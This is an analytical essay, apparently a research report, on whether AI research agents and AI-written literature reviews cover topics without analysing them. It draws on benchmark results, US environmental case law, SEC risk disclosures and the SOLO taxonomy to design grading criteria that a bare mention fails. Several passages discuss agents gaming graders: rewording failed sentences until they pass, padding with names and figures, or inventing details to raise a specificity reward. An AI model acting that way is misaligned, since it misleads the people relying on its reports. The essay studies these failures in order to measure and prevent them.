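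StepFun's training reward was already fairly strict. It gave no credit for a partly satisfied criterion and applied the full penalty for a partly present fault. This encourages the agent to meet both parts of a two-part criterion, but it doesn't make analysis necessary when a criterion only requires the report to mention a topic.

When the developers told the agent to use fewer lists and offer deeper insights, it often stopped writing too early and left out required points. They therefore changed the training examples to teach it to turn search results into connected paragraphs, with strict limits on bullet points. An AI judge compared pairs of reports and kept a new one only if it had more depth and better logic without losing coverage. The final agent scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, so writing in paragraphs did not prevent a higher checklist score, although the developers had also made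 other changes. In blind comparisons on 70 general tasks, human evaluators rated its reports about as deep as those of several commercial agents. It was slightly behind OpenAI's and Google's agents on tasks that required specialist reasoning, which the developers attribute mainly to its smaller size.

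## Do finished AI reports and literature reviews cover more than they analyse?

StepFun's evaluators found plenty of information but little analysis in reports by the company's earlier agents. If that is typical of AI writing, finished work should score higher on coverage than on analysis. AI-written literature reviews mostly fit this pattern, but research reports fit it less well because agents still leave out much of what graders look for.

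### Polished reports that miss parts of the request

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 50 report tasks in 13 fields. Experts rewrote questions from a very difficult exam as requests for reports and removed anything that gave away the answers. They also wrote notes on what a good report must contain. GPT-5.2 used these notes to score every report from 1 to 10 on 101 items, some about whether a component is present and others about its quality.

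| Research agent | Format and style | Analysis | Meeting the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.51 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.41 | 5.56 | 4.66 |
| WebThinker | 7.32 | 4.74 | 4.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.17 | 5.31 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.05 | 4.80 | 4.22 |

All five agents write reports that look professional but only partly meet the request. However, every agent scores 0.4 to 0.9 points higher for analysis than for meeting the request. An agent that mentioned everything and analysed nothing should instead score higher for meeting the request.

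This is only weak evidence against listing, because the request score does more than count mentions. The items that check whether a component is present also require the report to address it fully, so a bare mention can lower the score. Scores on different dimensions also aren't directly comparable, since a 5 for analysis may be easier to earn than a 5 for meeting the request. The AI scores correlate with experts' ratings at 0.73, but that shows only that they put reports in a sensible order.

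Within the request dimension, agents do especially badly at stating their scope. According to Han and colleagues, reports often fail to specify what they cover, what they leave out, and the assumptions behind those choices. The bridge report would have this fault if it compared the costs of repair and replacement without stating that it left out the cost of closing the road. A statement of scope contains much of what belongs in a limitations section, which is one of the council's six elements.

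Web search did not improve the models' scores for analysis or for meeting the request. GPT-5.2's scores hardly changed, Claude Opus 4.5's each fell by about half a point, and Qwen's fell by more than 0.8. Han and colleagues suggest that using many outside sources can make the problem less clearly defined and the argument less clearly structured. Finding more material also gives an agent more to list. Search is still useful, because it raised Claude's score for the accuracy and support of its claims from 2.27 to 6.92.

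### What fails in research reports

Sharma and colleagues scored reports from commercial agents against a set of criteria, giving half credit for those partly satisfied. Google's agent earned 67.7% of the available points, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. The researchers then calculated how much each category of criterion contributed to a report's failures.

Implicit criteria accounted for the largest share of failures, at 45% to 49%. These criteria cover points that a well-informed reader would expect but the request does not mention, such as a medical treatment's side effects or cost. Synthesis criteria accounted for 25% to 29%, and explicit requirements for about the same. Each figure is an average over only the tasks that have that kind of criterion, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The paper's text attributes 45% to 50% of all failures to implicit reasoning and synthesis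 together, which does not match its chart.

A category's contribution also depends on how many criteria it has, so the figures do not show that agents are worse at synthesis than at following explicit instructions. They indicate that much of the failure is omission, because a report usually fails an implicit criterion by leaving the point out. A failed synthesis criterion is closer to a bare mention, since the report may contain all the facts without connecting them.

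Scores fell only moderately on requests that need several steps of reasoning, although the paper describes the drops as sharp. Google's agent dropped from 71.9% on one-step requests to 66.1% on those needing at least four steps, OpenAI's from 69.1% to 64.9%, and Perplexity's from 59.3% to 55.9%. Google's and OpenAI's agents lost slightly more, over 6 points each, between requests on a single topic and requests that span many sources or unrelated fields, so for these two agents covering a wide subject was at least as hard as reasoning through a long problem.

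### Longer reports and insight

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare coverage and analysis more directly in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*. They gave 100 queries to four commercial agents, and an AI grader rated the reports from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including comprehensiveness (covering the topic without major omissions) and insightfulness (going beyond a compilation of information). They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

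| Agent | Average length (tokens) | Comprehensiveness | Insightfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 2.96 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.38 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.01 | 0.56 |
| Google | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.22 | 0.43 |

All four agents scored lower for insight than for comprehensiveness. OpenAI's reports were more than five times as long as Perplexity's and scored 0.41 points higher for comprehensiveness but only 0.05 higher for insight, so their extra length mostly added coverage. Length does not fully explain the scores, though, because Qwen's reports scored highest on both measures and were shorter than OpenAI's and Google's.

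The grader's marks for quality differed from the experts' by 0.72 points on average, which is more than any difference in the table. Random errors largely cancel out over 100 reports, but a consistent tendency to mark insight more harshly than experts do would not. But the definition of comprehensiveness already rules out superficial treatment of important subtopics, so a grader that counted mere mentions might have found a larger difference. The ranking of the agents deserves less trust than the differences within each row, because several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and the team tuned the grading instructions on Qwen's reports.

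### Required items that are present but do not match

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) separated the presence of a required item from its content. It tested 11 models on 1,050 professional writing tasks, such as summarising a court case or writing up a patient's visit, and compared the results with human-written versions. Experts designed or checked a list of required items for each type of document. A case summary for lawyers, for example, must identify the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy the plaintiff wants.

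For each item, one language model extracted whatever the AI-written document contained about it, and another compared this with the human version. The models wrote something about more than 67% of the required items. But the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 score of only 26.8%, where F1 combines two shares:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of items where the human version contains everything the model wrote, and $R$ is the share where the model's version contains everything the human wrote.

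A low F1 can come from vagueness, errors or harmless additions, so the difference between 67% and 26.8% doesn't measure empty coverage alone. Suppose the human version of the bridge report says "one metre of the pier's foundation is exposed". If a model writes "part of the foundation is exposed", the item counts towards $P$ but not $R$. If it writes "0.1 metres", the item counts towards neither. A correct answer with an extra detail counts towards $R$ but not $P$. Ruan and colleagues emphasise errors, and warn that a document that appears complete may mislead readers into trusting it.

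Models that covered more items usually had somewhat higher F1 scores. The exception was summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, where higher coverage went with lower quality. Ruan and colleagues explain that the structure of such a report shows which elements to include, but the models could not identify which information mattered most to stakeholders. The report's headings work much like a visible checklist, which the models followed without choosing well among the contents.

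All 11 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the 26.8% score is no guide to what current agents can do. It is still useful to distinguish writing something about an item from getting it right.

### Newer agents still leave a lot out

*DRBench Pro*, from October 2026, tests more recent models. It measures only how much of a subject a report covers, so agents that had learned to mention everything should do well on it. The benchmark uses trees of linked topics built from Wikipedia. Each of the 144 cases has a central topic and ten research directions, each leading to related topics up to three links from the centre. Every link becomes a criterion, which a report meets by covering the relation between the two topics. The agent receives a general research request but not the tree.

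| Agent | Overall coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (with the researchers' search tools) | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% |

The table shows the five best agents and the weakest of the 16 in *DRBench Pro*. The best has a coverage score of only 57%, so omission is still common. However, some of the missing material would not belong in most reports. For example, a council that asks about a bridge would not need the history of the company that quarried its stone. A case has about 306 criteria on average, and around 80% of them concern topics three links from the centre.

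The amount of omission also depends on which model builds the tree and how the model writing the report searches. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original trees. When Kimi K2.6 built the trees, requests and criteria for ten cases, Claude Opus 5's coverage was 40.2%, compared with 56.8% on the original cases with the same central topics. Qwen3.8 Max had a breadth of 31.1% with its own web search and 46.6% with the researchers' search tools and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which suggests that some omissions come from the research rather than the writing.

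All 16 agents score between 2.5 and 14.1 points higher for depth than for breadth. Depth here measures how far a report follows chains of related facts, so these scores don't rule out that AI reports are broad and shallow. A report about the bridge could state that the bridge rests on a middle pier, that the pier stands on a foundation, and that floods are washing gravel away from the foundation. It would get full credit for this complete chain even if it never explained that a new bridge would come too late.

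The breadth formula gives the ten directions equal weight, while the depth formula gives more weight to those with the best-developed chains. Suppose a report covers every link in five directions and nothing in the other five. Its breadth is 50%. If those five directions carried a hypothetical 70% of the weight for depth, its depth would be 70%. This weighting favours reports that cover a few directions well, but the depth formula also reduces the credit for chains with missing links, so depth is not always higher than breadth.

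The depth score is still more than an artefact of the formula. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and for reports on the same case, their ranking by depth correlated with the benchmark's at 0.81. This supports using the score to compare agents, but depth and breadth remain on different scales, and the depth score still measures connected facts rather than analysis. The benchmark does contradict the claim that agents cover nearly everything.

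### How AI-written literature reviews compare with human ones

A literature review has to name earlier studies and also compare them, so it is a good place to look for a difference between coverage and analysis. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, a medical student spent seven and a half hours on a 3,044-word review about breast cancer that cited 25 studies. ChatGPT, given 12 prompts, took 15 minutes to produce a 3,260-word review that cited 42. Its review averaged about 78 words per study, compared with the student's 122.

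This evidence comes from a single pair of essays. A long list of references is also useful only if the studies exist. In *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote reviews without searching for papers. Only 36% of the best model's references matched real papers.

*DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of AI and human reviews. It tested three review-writing systems, each with three language models, and had three newer models grade the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average scores for the nine combinations.

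| Quality | AI reviews | Human reviews | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.05–4.67 | 4.85 | 0.18–0.80 |
| Future research directions | 3.74–4.12 | 4.60 | 0.48–0.86 |
| Gaps in existing research | 3.62–3.94 | 4.82 | 0.88–1.20 |
| In-depth comparison of methods | 3.18–3.62 | 4.56 | 0.94–1.38 |
| Critical analysis | 3.15–3.63 | 4.70 | 1.07–1.55 |

The human lead over AI is smallest for coverage and largest for critical analysis, which means explaining why methods give different results. The second-smallest lead is for future research, which a writer can easily supply as a list. *SurveyBench* (2025) similarly reports that most AI reviews included a section on future developments, but that they seldom brought the main ideas together and explained important concepts only superficially.

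The comparison with human reviews is not entirely fair, because Zhang and colleagues kept only 178 of the 446 human reviews they started with. To qualify, a review generally needed an average of at least 4 across seven qualities, which include every quality in the table except coverage. This selection raises the human scores for analysis and probably makes the human lead there look larger. It cannot explain why the AI reviews score about a point lower for critical analysis than for coverage, although the graders may have stricter standards for analysis.

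Human evaluators read 40 of the AI reviews and agreed closely with the AI graders on the seven qualities, so the result does not seem to depend on a quirk of the AI graders. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reviews, and current models might do better.

### A blind comparison with a smaller difference

Bao and colleagues also had three PhD students compare AI reviews with published human reviews on the same topics, without knowing which was which. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 15 AI reviews, all on computer science topics, with five under each of three conditions. Each student judged every AI review, which gives 15 judgements per condition. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Each cell shows how often the students judged the human review better, the two comparable, and the AI review better.

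| What the model received | Coverage | Critical analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic only | 6 / 5 / 4 | 7 / 4 / 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Papers chosen by a search system | 5 / 7 / 3 | 6 / 6 / 3 | 9 / 4 / 2 |
| The human authors' references and outline | 4 / 8 / 3 | 5 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 4 / 3 |

In every condition, the human reviews won on critical analysis just one more time than they won on coverage. If AI reviews were broad but uncritical, these readers should have noticed a larger difference. The human reviews' overall lead was much clearer, at 27 judgements to 7. The test shows that the pattern is not obvious to every reader, but it does not refute the result from *DeepSurvey-Bench*, because with five reviews per condition it could easily miss a moderate difference between the two qualities.

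One reason may be that the AI reviews were not especially complete. The researchers also extracted the key points from human reviews and checked automatically how many appeared in the AI versions. Even when given the human authors' references and outline, the best model covered only 54.7% of the key points. Like research reports, a review can contain little analysis and also leave out much of what an expert would include.

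### Listing, and a possible reason for it

Developers of review-writing systems often say themselves that these systems list sources without analysing them enough. *SurveyForge* (2025) notes that its system often falls back on "mechanical reference listing" when it should compare how methods developed. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) reports that AI reviews favour description over evaluative comparison, and that earlier systems share this weakness. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) claims an advantage in coverage because its system can process hundreds of papers in 15 to 20 minutes, but concedes that human authors question assumptions and methods more deeply. These are developers' impressions, not blind tests, but developers have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own product.

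Readers make similar comments about individual reviews. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) compares two reviews on AI for software engineering and favours the human one because it analyses trends, while the AI version "only lists the related work". *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares versions of one review written with different amounts of human work. The AI-written text seemed competent at first, but its most noticeable fault was that it discussed the papers too generally, both in the fully automatic version and in one for which a person had only chosen the papers.

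*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) is harsher about published reviews, describing them as "unorganized enumerations of topics or papers". Its evidence is weaker because its authors only suspect that AI wrote these reviews, and people can write such lists too.

Some of the listing may occur because the systems in *STRUCTSURVEY* and *SurveyGen* worked from abstracts rather than full papers. An abstract presents a study's main result and seldom mentions a small sample or a weak control group. A model that has read only abstracts can list what 50 studies found, but it has little basis for deciding which of them to trust. Training such a model not to list findings would not help much, but giving it the full papers might.

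### Where experts valued the breadth

A broad draft can save time for someone about to write a review, even when its analysis is weak and all the comparisons still need work. In *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing*, nine experts on Langmuir films (layers one molecule thick on the surface of water) evaluated an AI-written review of their field. The review drew on 137 papers, and the researchers considered it the best of five versions. The experts called it an excellent starting point, although it would not meet the standards of a prestigious journal.

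*Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in three research papers by an AI system that had also run the experiments. Expert readers praised the clear writing and the comprehensive use of earlier literature, but criticised some of the theoretical distinctions, the statistical reporting and the interpretation of results. One piece of analysis, a section on alternative explanations, did impress them.

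Neither group was choosing between an AI text and a human one, but readers in the blind comparison by Bao and colleagues were. They judged the AI review better on coverage in 10 of 45 cases, but better overall in only 7. Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on the tasks involved in a medical systematic review and reached the conclusion in their title, *Human researchers are superior to large language models*. Breadth is also more useful to an expert, who can supply the missing analysis, than to the council, which commissioned its report because it could not do that analysis itself.

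### Limitations sections

Limitations are easy to mention without substance, because almost every study has some and a writer can state them in general terms. According to *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025), researchers often underreport the limitations of their work and hedge those they do mention, to satisfy editors. An AI-written limitations section with little substance may be no worse than many published ones, and a model trained on published papers has had many such examples to imitate.

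*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) tests a related skill, finding the limitations of other people's papers. Models did best on problems with the analysis of results and worst on problems with the literature review. The weakness on literature reviews matters for research agents because their work consists largely of finding and combining sources. An agent that cannot tell when a paper has overlooked important studies will probably struggle to notice the same gap in its own report.

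But criticising a finished paper differs from admitting a weakness in one's own argument. The low scores for scope in *DEER* are more relevant because they concern what agents write about their own reports. They are consistent with agents handling limitations poorly, but a low score could mean either that a report left out its limits or that it mentioned them without substance. In the bridge report, "This report relies on publicly available data" would be an empty mention, while "Two surveys give only a rough rate, so the pier could reach its limit before 2031" would give the council a reason not to wait.

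### Complaints about "workslop"

Employers have a broader complaint about "workslop", the popular name for AI documents that look finished but leave the recipient to do the work. Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, describes two articles from that magazine reporting that low-quality AI output erodes trust between colleagues, leads to worse decisions and costs companies millions in hidden rework. Herrera gives a figure of $9 million a year.

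The total cost of redoing poor AI documents cannot show how common bare mentions are, because it combines documents redone for a false number, a buried main point, an answer to the wrong question or a lack of any analysis. Surveys of how often employees receive poor AI work have the same problem, since two people may call work poor for different faults. Employees may also blame AI for a document that a colleague wrote badly without it.

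Time spent on rework also reflects only the faults that somebody notices. If the council reads "Replacing the bridge also carries risks", finds nothing wrong with it and votes, the empty sentence adds nothing to that time, even though the pier is still failing.

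## When is one sentence enough?

A single sentence on a required element is not always a fault. Some elements hardly matter to the case, and a report that analysed them at length would bury the ones that do. Suppose the bridge report deals with one alternative in this line:

> A ferry would cost more each year than a new bridge, so this report does not consider it further.

The line gives a reason that the council can check against the section on costs, and what follows from that reason. "The report also considered a ferry" is shorter but leaves out both.

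One sentence is enough if the element could not change the recommendation and the writer says why. It can also be enough if nobody has better information and the writer explains why, or if another document contains the analysis and the writer points to it. Writers can easily abuse these excuses. Judges, company regulators and teachers have dealt with the problem for decades.

### The "hard look" in US environmental law

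The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. If the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which opponents can challenge in court. The judges check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, not whether the project is a good idea.

In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that required agencies to discuss effects in proportion to their significance, and to say only enough about a minor effect to show why it needed no further study. A minor effect could need only a sentence, but the sentence had to contain that reason. The White House rescinded the regulations in 2025, but the courts have a similar test, which requires a "reasonably thorough discussion of the significant aspects" of the probable consequences.

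An appeals court applied that test in *Neighbors of Cuddy Mountain v. United States Forest Service* (1998; full text in the Environmental Law Reporter). The Forest Service wanted to sell 18.8 million board feet of timber from a national forest in Idaho. Three other sales planned nearby would also remove old trees, the habitat of the pileated woodpecker. The agency wrote several paragraphs about the combined effect. It warned that logging could isolate the birds, saw "some risk" that the remaining forest would be too small for them, and promised to monitor the situation.

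The court found this insufficient because the agency had not stated how much old forest the other three sales would remove, or whether they would affect the same birds. The judges ruled that general statements about "possible" effects and "some risk" are not a hard look unless the agency justifies why it could not be more definite. The general passage about the bridge would fail for the same reason. It runs to several sentences, names real hazards and recommends monitoring, but does not give the size of any risk.

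The judges treated a list of remedies the same way. The Forest Service admitted that logging would wash sediment into three creeks where redband trout lived. It offered to improve other streams in return, for example by fencing out cattle, but said nobody could quantify the benefit with present data. The court objected that the agency had neither estimated how well the measures would work nor explained why it couldn't. Saying that data are missing is therefore not enough. If the bridge report had no survey of the foundations, its writer would have to explain why, for example because the river had been too high for divers.

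The agency also lost on a point it had supported with precise numbers. The forest's management plan required a minimum share of old trees within each woodpecker's home range. The Forest Service calculated that 79 acres would remain in the sale area, just above a minimum of 75. But it had never worked out how many home ranges the sale affected, so the figure didn't show whether each one would keep the required share. This failure broke a separate law on forest management.

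A reference to another document can also be inadequate. The Council on Environmental Quality's digest of 1998 cases describes a dispute over logging in the Umatilla National Forest. The Forest Service argued that its assessment of one timber sale was adequate when read with the impact statement for the whole forest. The court disagreed. The assessment gave no routes for 18 miles of logging roads and no estimate of the sediment they would produce.

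The judges in *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Austin*, a later case about logging in areas without roads, wrote that a conclusion with no analysis does not meet the standard, and that asking for the "barest minimum of analysis" is hardly nitpicking. By that standard, the sentence "The rust on the railings does not affect the decision" is too little. If the writer adds that an inspector found the rust to be only cosmetic, one sentence is probably enough.

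### More deference since 2025

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less. Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) covers a dispute over a planned 88-mile railway in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal board that approved the line for leaving oil drilling and refining at either end out of its analysis of the effects. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that the lower court owed the board substantial deference and that the act did not require the board to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the majority as calling deference the "bedrock principle" of such cases.

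The ruling also supports brevity when an effect lies outside the decision. The bridge report can leave out pollution from the quarry that supplies the stone and say so in one sentence on scope. Another part of the ruling would be harmful as an instruction to a research agent. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the court reaffirmed that an agency need not analyse effects that it has no authority to prevent. An agent following that rule could leave floods out of the bridge report because the council has no power over them, even though they are the reason to protect the pier.

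The case was about how far an agency has to look, so it did not settle whether vague statements about a project's own effects are enough. But its language on deference is general, and judges who follow it will probably accept thinner passages than the judges in the Cuddy Mountain case did. The council has less reason to be as lenient with an AI agent. Judges defer to a federal agency because the law makes the agency responsible for the decision, but the council is still responsible for the bridge when an AI agent writes the report.

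### Counting names and figures in company reports

Since 2005, US companies have had to describe their most significant risks in a section of the annual report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, tells them to avoid generic risks that could apply to any firm. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives the example of a building-materials company that briefly noted that market conditions could affect its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called the note "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the company.

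Companies may have a motive for writing such notes. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that a risk section may count as cautionary language that protects a company in lawsuits over its forecasts. A long list can therefore help the company even if investors learn little from it.

Hope and colleagues measured how specific these sections are with a simple ratio:

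$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\text{number of specific names and figures}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A program counts mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" contains two such items, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" contains none. The average risk section had about five items per 100 words. To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate extracts for specificity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the program's, so the measure captures part of what readers mean by "specific".

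Specificity also predicted how strongly investors reacted. Across 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011, more specific risk sections were associated with larger abnormal share price movements, up or down, in the three days around filing. The effect was small. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%. The specificity of the 2006 sections did not predict price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the sections were compulsory, which makes it less likely that some lasting feature of the companies explains the result.

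A second test used 627 sets of valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give an optimistic, a pessimistic and a central value for each company. If analysts understand a company's risks, wider ranges should go with larger errors in the central value a year later. Hope and colleagues found this relation only for companies with highly specific risk sections. Both results are correlations, but they suggest specific disclosures help readers judge risk.

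Calculated by hand for the bridge report, the ratio is zero for both weak passages. The passage that addresses the risk has 104 words and six items that count: four calendar years, "next summer" and the £200,000. Its score is 0.058, about the average for a company. The depths of exposed foundation matter most, but they don't count because lengths are not among the seven categories.

A writer could beat that score without any analysis:

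> On 4 March 2026, Carver Ltd of Leeds told the council that bridge projects carry risks.

This sentence has a date, a company and a place in 16 words, so it scores 0.19. A writer can also raise the score by cutting the reasoning. The sentence with the divers' findings scores 0.087 by itself, which is higher than the score with the explanation and the recommendation included.

Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold specific details but cannot give false or misleading ones. This is a reasonable simplification for companies that answer to a regulator and to shareholders who can sue. An agent whose training reward included this ratio would have no such reason to avoid false details, and might invent Carver Ltd.

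Counting names and figures is a limited way to measure substance, even when companies are honest. The paper's example of a highly specific section comes from Williams Controls, which makes vehicle parts. It names five customers with their shares of sales, including 17% for Volvo, and then states that losing any significant customer would hurt revenues, which any firm could write. The example of low specificity, from Tennant Company, contains no names or figures but gives a reasoned risk particular to the company. It explains that Tennant's products generally cost more than its competitors' because it invests in research, and that customers may not keep paying the difference in a weak economy.

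### Listing points and relating them

Teachers can measure the reasoning instead with the SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) taxonomy, which John Biggs and Kevin Collis published in 1982. *Enhancing teaching through constructive alignment* (Biggs, 1996) describes its five levels. The right-hand column applies them to the bridge report.

| Level | What the writer does | Passage on risks |
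|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Misses the point | "The bridge is a popular landmark." |
| Unistructural | Picks up one or a few aspects | "Replacing the bridge also carries risks" |
| Multistructural | Treats several aspects separately | The general passage on budgets, closures, the river and ageing |
| Relational | Connects the aspects into a whole | The passage that compares the pier's condition with the opening date and recommends laying rock |
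| Extended abstract | Generalises to new cases | "Before replacing any bridge, the council should check that the old one will last until the new one opens." |

The one-sentence version only just reaches the second level, because it doesn't name a risk. For the council, the important boundary is between the multistructural and relational levels, and adding a fifth or tenth risk to the general passage would not make it relational. Biggs graded a course for teachers in Hong Kong this way. Students who knew a reasonable amount of content but could not easily apply it got a C, and those who could apply it got a B. The final grade was the highest level a student showed, so a longer list could not make up for a missing connection.

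The taxonomy and the specificity ratio detect different faults. A report that gives the depth of exposed foundation, the safe limit and the opening date in three separate sentences is precise but still multistructural. "Delays raise costs, and higher costs cause more delays" relates two risks, but it is true of almost any bridge.

Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. Auckland UniServices' *Cognitive Processes in asTTle* (2004), a report on a New Zealand school test, classifies answers to the question "Why does it get dark at night?" Its example of a relational answer wrongly states that the sun goes around the earth.

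Teachers also don't always agree on the level. Auckland UniServices cites a study in which 30 teachers classified test questions. They chose the correct level 60% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level still matters here, because a list and an analysis are only one level apart.

A relational report does not need a relational passage on every element. The ferry and the rust on the railings need only one line each. The council would do better to apply the scale to the whole report and check that the report connects its recommendation to the elements that could change it.

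### Writing to the marking criteria

Tutors and students also work to the marking criteria when they know exactly what earns marks. For *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005) interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education in England and Wales. Tutors turned official criteria into templates and bullet points. One drew up a crib sheet because the exam boards wanted to see technical terms. Students handed in drafts, learned which criteria they had missed and tried again. An agent does much the same when it revises a report using an AI grader's list of failed criteria.

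The coaching helped more learners stay on and gain qualifications. But it also encouraged them to do little more than meet the criteria. In *Assessment as learning*, Torrance (2007) concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

This worry applies only partly to AI reports, because a college sets an essay so that the student learns, whereas the council wants the report itself. If the criteria covered everything that makes a report useful, an agent could write only to the criteria without doing harm. The study also relied on interviews, observations and questionnaires, and did not test whether coached students wrote emptier work. Some criteria did ask for analysis at the higher grades. One student said that a top answer had to be relevant and link back to earlier points, but added that actually doing it was "another thing."

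Some assessors also did part of the candidate's work. One asked a trainee mechanic how a brake pipe rusts from the inside and, after a wrong answer and several hints, explained that brake fluid absorbs moisture. "I knew it was something in the fluid," the trainee replied. AI graders make a similar mistake when they work out a conclusion themselves and then credit the report with it.

### What carries over to AI reports

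The rule of proportion is easy to apply to an agent. The council can tell it to analyse the elements that could change the recommendation and to give each of the others a sentence with a reason. But this permission creates a new shortcut, because writing "this does not affect the decision" takes as little effort as any other bare mention, and an agent could write it even about the failing pier.

In court, opponents of a project have a strong incentive to find such sentences. The groups that sued over Cuddy Mountain picked out the weak passages, so the judges did not have to search the whole impact statement. An AI grader usually has no such help. The council could ask a second agent to argue that an element dismissed in the report does matter, though nothing in these fields shows how well that would work.

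The comparison with courts sending work back holds only in part. An agent in Anthropic's loop may respond to a failed criterion with new analysis, or it may just reword the sentence until it passes. The Forest Service had more at stake, because the court stopped further logging until the agency completed the missing studies. But loggers had already done about 30% of the work before the groups sued, and the timber sale was complete by the time of a later appeal, *Neighbors of Cuddy Mountain v. Alexander*. Perkins Coie notes that, after the Seven County ruling, a court that sends an analysis back does not always have to suspend the project in the meantime. The council is in a better position than the groups were, because it can postpone its own vote.

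Access to the evidence behind the text is the hardest thing to carry over to AI grading. The Cuddy Mountain judges could consult the agency's files, where its own experts had complained that the proposed measures were too general to show where, how or when anyone would use them. An AI grader usually has only the request, the report and the criteria. If the report states that an inspector found the rust on the railings to be cosmetic, the grader can confirm that the sentence contains a reason, but it would need the inspection record to confirm that anyone inspected the railings.

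## How can a criterion be written so that a bare mention fails it?

The wording of the criteria matters a lot because an AI grader usually has little else to go on. The council can start with "the report discusses risks" and add one requirement at a time. After each addition, it should look for the easiest passage to write that would still pass. The table applies each version to the three passages about the bridge: the single sentence, the general passage about budgets, closures and the river, and the passage about the failing pier. Each row includes the requirements of the rows above it.

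| Criterion | Single sentence | General passage | Pier passage | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report discusses risks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Both weak passages |
| It names the risk most likely to change the recommendation | Fail | Fail | Pass | "The risk that matters most is flood damage to the middle pier." |
| It gives the size of that risk and the evidence for it | Fail | Fail | Pass | The divers' measurements, with no conclusion |
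| It says what follows for the recommendation | Fail | Fail | Pass | A full analysis of a minor risk |
| If no risk could change the recommendation, one sentence of reasons is enough | Fail | Fail | Pass | "No risk affects the decision, because the design is a standard one." |

The second version already separates these three passages. The later demands matter because an agent that sees the criterion, or is trained against it, will write passages different from these.

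"Most likely to change the recommendation" is also better than "most serious". An earthquake is a serious risk, but it could destroy the old bridge or a new one, so it doesn't help the council choose between them. "Size" needs a definition too, since it could mean how likely a risk is, how much damage it would do or how soon it could happen. The pier passage gives the timing of a collapse but not its cost, so a grader who expected a cost might fail it.

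The last row applies the rule of proportion, but it should also require a reason that the reader can check. The full criterion could read:

> The report names the risk most likely to change its recommendation. It states how likely, how damaging or how soon that risk is, gives the evidence, and explains how the risk affects the recommendation. If no risk could change the recommendation, one sentence saying so is enough, provided it gives a reason the reader can check against evidence in the report.

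The same pattern works for other elements. For alternatives, the report could name the strongest rival to its recommendation and explain what would have to be true for it to be the better choice. For limitations, the report could name the gap in the evidence most likely to make the recommendation wrong and explain how the council could close it.

A longer criterion gives a careless grader more parts to overlook. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, wrong credit most often went to answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement. The council can therefore ask the grader about each part separately and give credit only if every answer is yes. It could also require the grader to quote the sentence that states the consequence.

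Even a perfect grader could pass a report that analyses the wrong risk. Suppose the report uses shops' takings to estimate that road closures would cost £40,000 in lost trade, recommends working at night, and calls lost trade the risk most likely to change its recommendation. The passage meets every part of the criterion even though the pier is failing, and the grader cannot tell from the report or the criterion that the pier matters more.

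### Three tests a grader can run

A grader can also test a passage directly by asking whether it could appear unchanged in a report on another subject, whether the conclusion would change without it, and whether a later section uses it. The table adds a fourth passage, which rules out a ferry because it would cost more each year than a new bridge.

| Passage | Would it fit another report? | Would deleting it change the conclusion? | Does a later section use it? |
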